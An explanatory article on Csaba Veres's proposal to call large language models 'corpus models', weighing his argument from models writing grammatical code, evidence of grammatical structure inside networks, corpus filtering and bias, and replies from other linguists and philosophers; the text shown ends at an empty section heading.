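# Csaba Veres's proposal to call large language models "corpus models"

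## What Veres proposed, and what a language model is

"Corpus model" is a proposed replacement for "language model", the usual name for AI systems that learn to predict text, such as the models inside ChatGPT. Csaba Veres, a cognitive scientist then at the University of Bergen in Norway, proposed the name in December 2021 in *Language Models are not Models of Language* (Veres, 2021). Veres wrote in the abstract that the name better reflects the "genesis and contents" of the model. Genesis refers to how engineers make the system, which is by training it on a corpus, a collection of texts that can include a large part of the public web. Contents refers to what the system holds after training, which on Veres's account is a set of statistical patterns in those texts. Veres holds that language is distinct from these patterns, and that a system can reproduce what people write in a language without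 giving anyone a theory of it.

Veres came to the subject from the psychology of language, with a doctorate in cognitive science from the University of Arizona and a thesis on the role of meaning in sentence parsing, the process of working out how the words of a sentence fit together. The University of Bergen's page *Csaba Veres* lists publications going back to experiments in the 1990s on subject–verb agreement and word recognition, followed by later work on ways of representing knowledge on the web. Veres worked in Bergen's Department of Information Science and Media Studies when the paper appeared and is now emeritus.

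### How the wording changed

The first version of Veres's paper went online on 13 December 2021. In the abstract, he calls "language model" misleading because deep learning models (many-layered neural networks) "are not theoretical models of language". He contrasts the names more sharply in the body, where he calls the old one "theory-laden" and the new one "more objectively accurate". The renaming takes up only one paragraph of the body and a few lines of the conclusion. Veres spends most of the paper defending a different claim, that neural networks which write grammatical computer code cannot count as evidence against grammars.

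In a short follow-up commentary in May 2022, *A Précis of Language Models are not Models of Language*, Veres (2022) restated the argument from code and concluded that large neural models are "ill suited as comprehensive models of natural language". The commentary does not use the term "corpus model", so a reader could evidently accept the argument without adopting the name.

On 15 June 2022 Veres revised the long paper and retitled it *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, with the subtitle "they are Corpus Models". Although the name is now in the title, the abstract makes a more modest case for it. Veres now calls "corpus model" a "working term" and presents the renaming as a corollary of the argument from code. He dropped the clause about theoretical models from the abstract but kept "genesis and contents". The peer-reviewed version, *Large Language Models are Not Models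 of Natural Language* (Veres, 2022), takes up ten pages in IEEE Access and has the same abstract.

The renaming is a corollary, so it is weakened if the result it follows from is weak, but it also has some support of its own. Engineers do build these systems from corpora, whatever one thinks of grammar. It is a much bigger claim that the finished system contains only corpus statistics.

### What a language model is

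The textbook definition has nothing in it about grammar or the mind. For Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of a standard textbook, a language model is a machine learning model that predicts upcoming words. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Such a system can also assign a probability to a whole sentence, by the chain rule of probability. Write w₁ for the first word, w₂ for the second, and P(w₂ | w₁) for the probability of w₂ given that w₁ came before it. Then:

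P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The rule is exact and holds for any sequence of events, not only words, but its factors are hard to estimate. One could count how often a long run of words occurs in a corpus and how often each word follows it, but Jurafsky and Martin point out that even the entire web is too small for that, since people keep writing sentences nobody has written before. The simplest solution is a bigram model, which estimates the probability of each word from only the word before it.

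Their smallest example is a corpus of three sentences, "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". Two of the three begin with "I", so "I" has a probability of 2/3 at the start of a sentence. "am" follows two of the three occurrences of "I", so its probability after "I" is also 2/3. "Sam" follows one of the two occurrences of "am", and one of the two occurrences of "Sam" ends its sentence, so each of these has a probability of 1/2. The product of the four numbers gives "I am Sam" a probability of 1/9. "I am" has a probability of 2/9, although it is not a sentence in the corpus. "I like ham" is good English and all its words are in the corpus, but its probability is zero because "like" never follows "I" there. Even this small model is therefore more than a list of its training sentences, but it cannot tell a bad sentence from a good one whose word pairs are missing from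 the corpus.

Jurafsky and Martin also build a bigram model from a larger corpus of 9,332 sentences that people put to a restaurant-finding system in Berkeley, California. In this model, the word after "to" is usually a verb, which reflects English grammar. Sentences often begin with "I" because people are asking an assistant for help. "Chinese" is about six times as likely as "English" to follow "want", which reflects what the system's users wanted to eat. The model combines all of these patterns in one table of numbers, without marking which ones belong to the language. The table is a fair illustration of what Veres means by contents.

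Large language models replace the table with a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Engineers give the network a stretch of the corpus, and it calculates probabilities for the next word. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the actual next word would have received a higher probability. They repeat this across the corpus. The network actually works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, according to the philosophers Ladyman and Nefdt in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. A network trained on "we like eggs" and "I love ham" can therefore give "I like ham" a sensible probability even if that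 sentence wasn't in its training text.

Frederick Jelinek's speech recognition group at IBM first used the name "language model" for this technology, before the models were neural networks. A speech recogniser needs one component to score sounds and another to score words, so that it ranks "I will be back soonish" above "I will be bassoon dish", an example from Jurafsky and Martin. The group called the component for words the language model. They used the term to cover everything linguistic that affects which word comes next, including grammar and meaning, so their ambitions for it were large from the start, though they were engineering ambitions.

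Mathematicians define "language model" even more broadly. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a set of lecture notes, defines it as any probability distribution over all the finite strings that can be made from an alphabet, which is a finite set of symbols. The first example uses an alphabet with the single letter *a* and gives a string of n letters the probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. The empty string gets one half, "a" a quarter, "aa" an eighth, and so on, adding up to one. This model comes from a formula and involves no corpus, so "corpus model" would be the wrong name for it. Veres's term fits only trained models, which are the ones the paper is about. In the précis Veres also quotes a looser usage from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, for whom a language model is "any system trained only on the task of string prediction". Like Veres's term, that definition classifies models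 by how they were made.

### Grammar, competence and the corpus

What Veres sets against all this is a theory of a different kind. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957) the linguist Noam Chomsky treated a language as a set of sentences, finite or infinite, each of finite length and built from a finite stock of elements. A phrase structure grammar is a finite list of rewrite rules that generates the sentences in that set and no others. Veres takes a six-rule example from Chomsky's book:

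```
Sentence → NP + VP
NP → T + N
VP → Verb + NP
T → the
N → man, ball, etc.
Verb → hit, took, etc.
```

NP stands for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase and T for the article. Each arrow means that the symbol on its left can be replaced with what is on its right. The derivation starts with "Sentence", which becomes NP + VP. The NP becomes T + N, which becomes "the man". The VP becomes Verb + NP, where the verb becomes "hit" and the NP becomes "the ball" by the same rules. The result is "the man hit the ball". The steps also give the sentence a structure, in which "the ball" is a unit inside the larger unit "hit the ball".

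With two nouns and two verbs, these rules yield eight sentences. One is "the ball took the man", which is odd but well formed; "man the hit ball the" is not among them. A grammar of this kind determines whether a string belongs to the language, whereas a language model gives every string a number. If another rule allows a verb phrase to consist of "said" plus a sentence, the grammar also generates "the man said the man hit the ball", "the man said the man said the man hit the ball", and so on without end. Linguists call this property recursion. *The non-finite nature of language*, a page from a Lancaster University course in corpus linguistics, explains that no finite collection can contain all the sentences of a natural language because their number is potentially infinite.

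Chomsky meant such rules to describe competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language. Performance is what the speaker actually says or writes, which also depends on factors such as memory, attention and slips. "The ball the man the dog bit hit rolled away" obeys the rules of English (the dog bit the man, the man hit the ball, the ball rolled away), but most readers can't follow it and hardly anyone would write it. If it never appeared in a corpus, the limits of memory would be the reason.

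Chomsky therefore preferred speakers' judgements of acceptability as evidence. A corpus is a record of performance. It includes mistakes without marking them as mistakes, and it leaves out most possible sentences. A linguist can ask a speaker about any string of words, including one that nobody has ever uttered, and can learn as much from a "no" as from a "yes".

This broke with the linguistics of the day. An essay on Chomsky in The New York Review of Books describes how a typical American linguist before 1957 recorded a large number of utterances, treated this "corpus" as the subject matter, and classified its elements. The break was perhaps less clean, since the Lancaster University page quotes a statement from the older, structuralist tradition in which the linguist already wants to account for "utterances which are not in his corpus at a given time". Still, anyone trained after Chomsky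 would distinguish a language from a corpus, so it is hard to accept Veres's contrast between a theory-laden name and an objective one. "Corpus model" accurately describes where the systems come from, but using the term also means taking a side in an old dispute about how a corpus relates to a language.

### Two senses of "model"

Engineers use "model" for a tool that assigns probabilities, and they judge it by how well it does so. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, rank language models by the probability each one gives to text held out of training. The score does not depend on whether anything inside the model resembles anything inside a speaker. Scientists also use "model" for a representation of something, such as the solar system, and judge it by what they can learn from it about the thing it represents. Language models got their name in the engineering sense, and Veres objects to people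 understanding it in the scientific sense.

Some people do hear it that way. Veres quotes the computer scientist Peter Norvig, who calls probabilistic models "our best tool for representing facts about language", and a textbook by Christopher Manning and Hinrich Schütze that describes cognition, including language, as "best formalized as probabilistic processes". These claims about language go well beyond the definition of a language model, but they did not come from a misunderstanding of the name. Norvig argued for his position openly, against Chomsky, and could hold it under any terminology. A new label would therefore help casual readers more than it would help settle the dispute among specialists.

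The disagreement also depends on the standard for a scientific model. Veres used the word "theoretical" in the first abstract, which sets a high standard. Ladyman and Nefdt, who cite Veres and say that their own interest is not in nomenclature, set a lower one. For them, a scientific model may be approximate, cover only some aspects of its target, and leave out causes and mechanisms altogether. Their example is the best Earth-centred astronomy, which predicted the motions of the planets to several significant figures despite putting the wrong body at the centre. By this standard they count large language models as good scientific models of certain aspects of human language. Veres could accept the example and keep the complaint, because Earth-centred astronomy captured the regularities in the observations but missed the arrangement behind them. They would still disagree about whether the target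 is the sentences people produce or the grammar that, on Chomsky's hypothesis, lies behind them.

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, reject the assumption that "a natural language" exists as a distinct and complete thing that a large language model could capture. Like Veres, they think people mistake an engineering achievement for something more. But Veres leaves room for a definite object, a grammar, that a better theory might describe, while Birhane and McGann think the belief in a complete object is part of the mistake.

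Veres replaces "language" with "corpus" but keeps the word "model", so the term is still ambiguous. In the engineering sense, a corpus model is a tool built from a corpus, and few would dispute that description. In the scientific sense, it is a representation whose target is the training texts themselves. The fact that these systems are built from a corpus supports only the engineering reading. Whether they also represent the corpus depends on what they contain.

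## How the argument from computer code leads to the new name

Veres's account of what models contain begins with programming languages. Some researchers had drawn large conclusions from the success of neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said in a Turing Award speech that machine translation was "the final nail in the coffin of symbolic AI", the approach that builds systems from symbols and explicit rules. If machines can handle language without rules, perhaps people do too. Veres replies with an indirect proof, which assumes a claim and derives an absurdity from it:

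1. Suppose that success at language tasks makes neural networks a good explanation of natural language, with no need for a grammar.
2. Neural networks of the same kind also succeed at writing well-formed computer code.
3. Unless someone can point to a relevant difference, they must then be a good explanation of programming languages too, with no need for a grammar.
4. That is absurd, because the grammar of a programming language determines which programs are well formed.
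5. The supposition is therefore false, and the networks' success is no evidence against grammar in natural language.

Step 4 is documented history. John Backus of IBM was inspired by Chomsky's phrase structure grammars when he devised a notation for the syntax of programming languages, now known as Backus–Naur form. One rule in this notation allows a statement to consist of "if", an expression, "then" and another statement. The rule is recursive, so "if" statements can be nested without limit. The software that runs a program rejects any text that breaks such rules.

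Ladyman and Nefdt misread the argument. They say it is based on the grammar of "the programming code underlying their construction", meaning the code engineers use to build the networks, but Veres is talking about the code that models write. The version they describe would also be much weaker, since meteorologists write their simulations in languages with grammars and nobody concludes from this that the weather has a grammar.

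For step 2, Veres relies mainly on two sets of tests from 2021. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tested four models on APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems ranging from introductory exercises to competition tasks. Veres reports that syntax errors occurred in about 3% of the programs GPT-Neo wrote for the introductory problems and about 5% of those it wrote for the competition problems. Jacob Austin and colleagues used easier problems and models of various sizes. About 80% of the programs written by the smallest models were syntactically correct, as were over 90% of those written by the larger models. Many programs in both studies did the wrong thing, but Veres's proof depends only on their syntax.

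These models are long out of date, but that doesn't weaken the argument, which rests on the models' success and so gets stronger as they improve. Veres contrasts it with *Perceptrons*, the book in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on early neural networks. The book lost its force once engineers built better networks.

### How much the proof proves

Someone who accepts the supposition could still resist step 3. Python has a published grammar, so nobody would take a network's success as a sign that Python lacks one. English has no such document, and there the same success might still count for something. Let E be the networks' success and G the hypothesis that a language rests on a grammar. How strongly E counts against G depends on the ratio

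P(E | not G) / P(E | G)

The top number cannot be more than 1, so the ratio cannot be more than 1 / P(E | G). With code, G is true and the networks still succeed, which suggests that P(E | G) is high. If it is 0.9, E can raise the odds against G by at most a ninth. Veres's conclusion almost entirely holds, but as a claim that the evidence is weak rather than as a strict proof.

But that estimate depends on the grammar. Python's is small and explicit. Many generative linguists, who work in Chomsky's tradition, held that nobody could learn the grammar of a human language from examples alone, without inborn knowledge of its form. If they were right, the networks were unlikely to succeed. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, the linguists Futrell and Mahowald (2026) recall a 2015 paper on pairs such as "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?"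 and the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?". Chomsky and his co-authors thought statistical methods could not tell such sentences apart without built-in formal structures. Neural networks have since learned many dependencies between a question word and the gap it leaves in the sentence. This counts against the claim that grammar cannot be learned from examples alone, and the argument from code gives no reason to keep that claim.

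The argument also does not establish that English has a grammar. If a network's success is uninformative about whether a language has a grammar, the case for grammar has to rest on other evidence, such as speakers' judgements.

### Eliminative and implementational networks

Step 1 concerns eliminative networks. In 1988 Steven Pinker and Alan Prince used this term for networks whose parts cannot be matched in any principled way to the symbols and steps of a rule system. Any description of such a network in terms of rules is a rough shorthand. An implementational network, by contrast, carries out a system of symbols and rules in another medium.

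Veres's example of an implementational network is one that researchers trained on strings with some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, such as "ab", "aabb" and "aaabbb". The rewrite rules S → ab and S → aSb generate all such strings. The researchers found units in the network that counted the symbols, and what these units do corresponds to steps in a symbolic procedure. If human language worked this way, the grammar would still be the explanation and the network would show how neurons might carry it out, so only an eliminative network would be a rival to grammar.

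Veres places large language models on the eliminative side, drawing partly on a criterion from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. A symbolic system can infer P from "P and Q" whatever P and Q stand for, because the rule applies to the form of the expression. On Veres's account, a network makes the inference only because its training examples linked the two, and it would fail with complex formulas absent from its training data. He also cites Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who point out that "Tuesday" and "Thursday" behave alike in a network because it represents them with similar vectors (lists of numbers), not because an axiom puts them in the same class.

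The claim about new formulas is a prediction, and later results count against it. The philosopher Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, reviews tests in which researchers keep certain combinations of familiar elements out of the training data. Early networks did badly on the missing combinations, but many later ones did well after researchers adjusted the architecture, varied the training examples or trained the network on many related tasks. The point about weekdays is correct, but a network could represent them by similar vectors and still have a mechanism that treats all nouns alike.

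### From the proof to the name

The argument so far doesn't establish what models do contain, and Veres addresses that separately. A programming language has a precise grammar, he writes, but his hypothesis is that language models do not learn it. Austin and colleagues had speculated that models do learn this grammar from data, but Veres points out that this would make the networks implementational after all. He considers it most parsimonious to hold that models handle English and Python through the same mechanisms and learn the grammar of neither.

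Veres asserts this more than he argues for it. Parsimony favours one mechanism over two, but a model that learned a grammar for both code and natural language would also have only one kind of mechanism. Veres cites a study in which networks trained on an artificial language of arithmetic expressions encoded its structure in much the same way as networks encode the structure of natural language. That supports a shared mechanism, but the arithmetic language has a grammar, so the study gives no reason to think the mechanism is anything other than a learned grammar. The syntax figures do not help either. Human programmers leave out brackets even though they know the rules, and a model might make syntax errors 3% of the time whether it had no grammar or had learned one imperfectly.

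The proof doesn't depend on the hypothesis that models don't learn Python's grammar. If they do learn it, their success depends on a grammar and can hardly be evidence against one. If they don't, the proof works as Veres states it. But if a model holds a working grammar of Python or English, the name "corpus model" correctly describes where the model came from but leaves out part of what it contains. The case for the new name therefore requires, in addition to the proof, an empirical claim about what models contain and the points about training data that Veres makes just before he proposes the term.

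Evidence that grammatical structure plays no part in producing a model's output would support the empirical claim. It would count against the claim if researchers found parts of a network that track grammatical units across many different sentences, and if changing those parts changed the output as the grammar predicts.

### Evidence of grammar inside models

Veres discusses one finding that seems to point this way. In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning examined the vectors a network uses to represent the words of a sentence. They looked for a single linear transformation that would make the distances between vectors match the distances between words in the sentence's parse tree, counted in steps along its branches. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the word next to "are" is "cabinet", but in the tree "are" is closer to "keys", the noun it has to agree with. Hewitt and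 Manning found such a transformation, so the vectors in some sense contain the trees.

Veres accepts the result but doubts that the trees affect what the model does. Borrowing a distinction from Nefdt, he argues that structure can be visible in a system's states without causing what the system does next. His caution was reasonable, because Hewitt and Manning's method is a form of probing, in which researchers train a small extra model to read some property off a network's internal states. Millière agrees that probing is "fundamentally correlational". A probe may find information that the network never uses, and a powerful enough probe may compute the property itself instead of reading it off the network.

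Researchers can test for causes, however, by altering a network's internal states and seeing how its output changes. Millière describes a 2018 experiment by Mario Giulianelli and colleagues, who trained a probe to read from a network's internal state whether a verb should be singular or plural. Where the network got the verb wrong, they adjusted that state slightly to move the probe's reading towards the right answer. The network's choice of verbs also improved, so it was using the information that the probe read.

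A 2024 study by Samuel Marks and colleagues went further and traced a mechanism for subject–verb agreement in a small language model. Fewer than 100 components accounted for a large part of the model's behaviour on this task. Early components detect whether the main subject is singular or plural. Others detect the start of a phrase or clause between the subject and verb, and carry the subject's number to the end of it, where later components favour the matching verb. The mechanisms for different kinds of intervening clause overlapped substantially, which suggests that the model uses a fairly general mechanism rather than a separate one for each kind.

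These components correspond to grammatical notions and drive the output, which Veres's hypothesis rules out. But they fall far short of a phrase structure grammar, because they cover only one rule of English in one small model, and they choose a verb form without generating sentences. The choice between eliminative and implementational networks may not fit a system that has some rule-like parts and many that are not.

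Futrell and Mahowald describe a 2025 study by Kabir Ahuja and colleagues, who trained networks on English-like text in which every verb came right beside its subject. The text therefore fit two rules equally well, one in which the verb agrees with its subject and one in which it agrees with the nearest noun. On sentences where the rules give different answers, the networks preferred "The key to the cabinets is" to "The key to the cabinets are", as the first rule requires. In another 2025 study, Sasha Boguraev and colleagues intervened on particular parts of a network and found structure shared by related sentence constructions. Futrell and Mahowald warn that an overly flexible method can find structure that isn't there.

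Most of this evidence comes from English. In a commentary on their article, Bjarki Ármannsson and colleagues report tests of a gender agreement pattern in Icelandic. Native speakers accepted 99% of the grammatical sentences and 0.3% of the ungrammatical ones. The models were state of the art in 2024, but the best reached only 57% accuracy, and almost all the others scored below chance. They had not learned a rule that speakers follow almost without exception. The evidence therefore undermines the claim that models learn no grammar, but it supports only the conclusion that they learn partial grammars, which are better in some languages than in others.

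Finding grammar in a network also does not make the network a theory. The linguist Müller (2025), in *Large Language Models*, accepts that networks encode which words depend on which, but points out that this does not explain why languages are built that way. Researchers could find these dependencies only because linguists had already developed the concept of dependency. For Müller, even a perfect replica of a speaker's brain would be a feat of engineering, not a theory of language. This supports Veres's original complaint that language models are not theoretical models, but it doesn't support the new name, since the replica would contain the speaker's grammar and nobody would call it a corpus model.

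### Whether linguists can learn from the models

Futrell and Mahowald's article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with commentaries and a reply. Futrell and Mahowald hold that language models can inform linguistics without replacing it, and they do not draw the conclusion that Veres set out to refute. They are "not eliminativists about grammatical structure", because they regard grammar as a real pattern, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a description that compresses and predicts what a system does, however messy its mechanism. In one of the commentaries, the psychologist Ben Ambridge comes closer to the position Veres opposes, calling the models an existence proof that a learner can acquire a productive grammar without abstract rules. Ambridge and Veres both assume that the networks build no such rules, except perhaps in a very diffuse form, but they draw opposite conclusions.

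Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, call the models "useless for linguistics". They argue that a language model is a probabilistic system that analyses strings of words, whereas the human mind builds hierarchical structures that determine meaning. The model also needs vast amounts of text, while children learn from very little. They also find the phrase "language models" confusing, because they expect a scientific model to be a theory of underlying mechanisms. Their complaint is close to Veres's, but they do not propose another name.

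Futrell and Mahowald reply that training a system on strings does not limit it to representing strings. People learn language from a stream of sound, but they come to know more than sounds. A model that assigns probabilities can also have hierarchical structure. Suppose each of the two nouns and two verbs in Chomsky's six-rule grammar has a probability of 1/2. Each of the grammar's eight sentences then has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, and every other string has a probability of zero. This is a phrase structure grammar, and by the textbook definition it is also a language model. If an engineer estimated its probabilities from a corpus, the model would come from a corpus and still contain a grammar.

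Bolhuis and colleagues also argue that models learn "impossible" languages, whose rules are unlike those of any human language, as easily as real ones, and that a system that can learn anything can't show what is special about human language. Veres makes a similar point when he calls neural models "universal mimics". The evidence is mixed. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, trained models on English and on several distorted versions of it, one of which required a marker exactly four tokens away from the verb. The models learned real English faster than any of the distorted versions. Bolhuis and colleagues answer that the differences were small or due to the general complexity of the distorted versions, and they cite later studies in which models did about as well on reversed text. Futrell and Mahowald note that people can learn such languages too. In a 2003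 experiment, volunteers learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. If some languages are harder than others for models to learn, then models are not quite universal mimics, and linguists could learn something from which languages are harder, even if, as Veres argues, the models' success at writing good English is uninformative.

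## Whether the training texts are what is modelled

Veres also argues for the name from how engineers choose training texts, and this argument does not depend on the proof from computer code. A model does better or worse at language tasks depending on its corpus, and Veres concludes that it models "not language per se, but the characteristics of the training corpora".

### What makes a good corpus

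Veres first points out that models trained on more varied text do better, and that researchers designed the Pile, a well-known collection, to be varied as well as large. Filtering the text also helps. Common Crawl is a collection of web pages gathered over 12 years. When Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI built GPT-3, they found that it gave better results after they filtered it, partly by comparing its pages with books. Other groups compared pages with Wikipedia instead. Guillaume Wenzek and colleagues, for instance, trained a model on Wikipedia and rated web pages by how well it predicted them.

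All this shows that the corpus matters, but not that it is what is modelled. Similarly, an opinion poll's result depends on whom the pollsters ask, but the poll is still about the electorate. Calling some corpora better than others even counts against Veres's conclusion. If the corpus were the target, a model that captured every pattern in the raw web crawl would be as good as one that captured every pattern in the filtered version. Engineers call the first model worse because they want it to do something other than represent its corpus.

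Veres makes a stronger point in asking what "quality" means. The paper that introduced the Pile uses "high-quality" 33 times without defining it. Its praise for Wikipedia suggests that the term means complete English sentences that an editor has checked. This is awkward for researchers who reject Chomsky's notion of grammaticality. Norvig, for example, complains that Chomsky excludes the noisy, uncertain speech of everyday life. If language is whatever people actually say, it is hard to justify discarding the clumsy parts. Veres warns that such researchers may be "smuggling grammaticality in by the back door".

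Norvig could defend some of the filtering, since removing menu bars, garbled characters and duplicated boilerplate doesn't remove anything people say to each other. An engineer can also filter simply to get a more useful tool. But Veres's criticism holds against anyone who presents the resulting model as evidence of how people actually use language, because they have to explain why some of that use is missing.

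Newer filters seem to select for something other than grammar. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied the common method of training a classifier to tell a small set of trusted documents from ordinary web text. Engineers keep the web pages that the classifier scores highest. If the classifier is as good as it can be, the score of a page x is

s(x) = P(x | trusted) / (P(x | trusted) + P(x | web))

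Suppose one kind of page makes up 10% of the trusted set and 10% of the web, while another makes up 4% of the trusted set and 1% of the web. The first kind scores 0.5 and the second 0.8, so the filter ranks the second kind higher, although the first is more typical of the trusted set. Nait Saada and colleagues found that stricter filtering generally made small models better at answering school science questions, but often made them worse at predicting the trusted documents. The filter works mainly by excluding bad text rather than by finding text that resembles the good examples.

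The trusted sets have also changed, and now include Reddit users' simple explanations and collections of instructions with answers. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German model, gives a more explicit criterion, educational value. A language model rates a sample of documents, and a second model learns from those ratings to rate the whole corpus. This answers part of Veres's complaint about vagueness. It also takes the corpus further from a fair sample of German, since most of what people say and write isn't educational.

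Filters can also select by who wrote the text. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) reports that GPT-3's filter favoured writing by authors from wealthy, urban and educated backgrounds, though the features it examined explained only a small part of the variation in the filter's scores.

### Bias in a corpus and bias in a language

Veres also thinks the new name would make bias easier to discuss. He says a biased language model might surprise people, whereas bias in a corpus model is "almost an expectation". An invented example shows why he has a point. In corpus A, "the nurse said" is followed by "she" 80 times and "he" 20 times. In corpus B, each pronoun follows 50 times. A model fitted to these counts gives "she" a probability of 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B. English grammar allows both pronouns equally, so the difference comes entirely from the corpora.

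If the phrase "the midwife whispered" occurs in neither corpus, though its words do, a table that counts what follows each phrase can't give a probability for the next word, because it would have to divide zero by zero. A trained network still gives one. It represents "midwife" much like "nurse" and "whispered" much like "said", so the network trained on A will probably favour "she" here too, while the one trained on B will give "she" and "he" closer to equal probabilities. Both will give "she" and "he" much higher probabilities than "him", because both corpora are in English, which uses a subject pronoun there.

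The name "corpus model" fits the 80-to-20 ratio, but it leaves out the network's ability to go beyond the corpus and the rule about subject pronouns, which the network would have learned from either corpus. The bias has also gone beyond the corpus. Corpus A contains no whispering midwives, so searching it for the phrase would not reveal the source of that "she".

Veres sums up the contrast: "Natural language is not biased. What people say or write can be biased." The nurse example fits this contrast well, but some conventions of languages do not. In French, a masculine plural such as *les étudiants* ("the students") can refer to a group of men and women, while the feminine *les étudiantes* refers only to women. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025), a study of how six models handle such forms in French, treats masculine generics as both a linguistic feature of French, German and Dutch and a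 bias.

Veres could reply that French also allows *les étudiantes et les étudiants*, so the bias lies in what people choose to write. Those choices do determine how often each form occurs. But only the masculine form can refer to a mixed group on its own, and that is part of what the forms mean. A perfectly balanced corpus of French would still show this, and a model would have to learn it to learn French well. Whether the convention is a bias is debatable. If it is, it belongs to the language, and a name that attributes it to the corpus would be misleading.

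### The "ultimate corpus"

The philosopher Grindrod replies directly to Veres in *Modelling Language using Large Language Models* (2024), later accepted by *Philosophical Studies*. Grindrod defends language models as scientific models of a public language, meaning a community's shared conventions rather than one speaker's knowledge. Because conventions exist in groups and have to show up in what people say, a very large record of many people's usage is a good place to look for them. Grindrod concedes that models also pick up other regularities from this record, including many facts about the world.

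On the view that Grindrod attributes to Veres, the ideal model would be one that, given the opening of its training corpus, could recite the rest. Engineers would regard such a model as a failure. They call this overfitting, and they take steps against it:

- They hold some text out of training and regularly test the model on it. If its predictions there start to get worse, the model is fitting accidents of the training text.
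- They use regularisation, which penalises overly complex solutions. GPT-3's engineers used a form called weight decay, which discourages very large values among the network's adjustable numbers.

Engineers also judge models by tasks other than prediction, such as recognising paraphrases or working out what a pronoun refers to, and they change the training when the results disappoint. BERT, an early model, was trained partly to identify whether one sentence had followed another in the original text. Researchers dropped this exercise from its successor, RoBERTa, after finding that it hurt performance on such tasks.

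Grindrod concludes that the model's real target is the "ultimate corpus", all the texts that could be produced in a language, of which the training corpus is a small part. This is a good answer to the idea that models merely store their training texts, although it shows what engineers aim for more than what they achieve.

It is less successful against Veres's point about filtering. Grindrod adds a proviso that the training data must be representative, and held-out text can't test that, because engineers usually take it from the same source as the training text. The nurse example shows the problem. A standard score for a prediction is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, so lower is better. On held-out text from the source of corpus A, where "she" follows 80% of the time, the model trained on A has an average score of

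0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 0.72

A model that gives each pronoun a probability of one half scores 1, so the model trained on A does better on the held-out test. If English speakers in general used the two pronouns equally often, the model trained on A would score about 1.32 on their texts and do worse than the model with equal probabilities. The held-out test rules out copying, but a model still scores better the more closely it matches its source, however skewed that source is.

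A set of possible texts like the "ultimate corpus" also doesn't determine how probable each text is, and a language model has to assign probabilities. The corpus contains both "the nurse said she" and "the nurse said he", because both are possible in English, but their probabilities have to come from how particular people actually used the language on particular occasions. Grindrod's reply works best for the conventions that nearly all English texts share, such as the one about subject pronouns, and worst for the frequencies that vary from one collection to another.

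### Sample and whole

Ladyman and Nefdt accept part of Veres's description, agreeing that language models are good models of the corpora they learn from, since they predict those texts well. But a corpus is a sample of all the language people have produced. To the extent that a model also predicts texts from outside its corpus, it is a good model of that larger body of language, even if it inherits some of the sample's bias. Ladyman and Nefdt compare this with cosmology, where researchers build statistical models of telescope data. Those are models of the data, and some of their features come from the instruments, but Ladyman and Nefdt argue that it would be wrong to deny that they are also models of the universe. They conclude that language models are "neither mere corpus models nor full models of human cognition".

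The comparison works only if researchers know how the sample relates to the whole. Astronomers study their telescopes and correct for the distortions they introduce. Language model developers often know little about whose writing is in a web crawl, and they filter the crawl for usefulness.

Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) examine this relation in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*. They treat a language model as a model of a variety of language, which they define as a population of texts picked out by who produced them, in what setting and in what period. Scottish novels written by women in the twentieth century are one variety, and English as a whole is another. Any corpus represents some variety, but it may do so badly. They write that a few emails and transcribed conversations from Great Britain represent British English, "just not very well".

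Grieve and colleagues thus expect bias as much as Veres does, but they keep the word "language". They attribute much of it to a mismatch between the variety of language that engineers want to model and the one their corpus represents. For example, a model will probably work badly for speakers of a dialect that is rare in its corpus. This account explains more than the name "corpus model" does, because a corpus is biased only relative to what it is supposed to represent. An 80 to 20 split correctly represents the source of corpus A but would misrepresent a population that splits evenly.

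*Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025) narrows the gap between corpus and language further. It takes up the views of the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak (1924–2016), who defined language as everything that is said and written. On this view, grammar is a summary that linguists draw from texts, rules differ from exceptions only in being more frequent, and an error that becomes frequent enough becomes the norm. Latin had a word for eighteen that meant "two from twenty", and almost all the languages that grew out of Latin replaced it with a form built by addition, such as the Italian *diciotto*, "ten and eight".

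Borchmann calls a language model "a direct model of textual corpus", which is nearly Veres's own phrase, and concludes that it therefore models language. If a language is the totality of texts, a corpus is just a sample of it. On that view, Veres's two sentences about bias can't both be true, because what people say and write is the language, so if one is biased, the other is too. Borchmann admits that today's corpora are unrepresentative and suggests choosing texts according to their circulation and influence, so Veres's worry about data selection remains, but as a worry about sampling.

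Few followers of Chomsky would accept the definition, since it leaves out every sentence that nobody has yet said. It also fits poorly with how the models work, since they assign probabilities to such sentences. Borchmann answers that frequent patterns serve as templates for new combinations, but then a description of the language has to include the templates as well as the texts. Still, the definition shows how much Veres's contrast depends on a view of language that other linguists reject.

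### Training beyond the corpus

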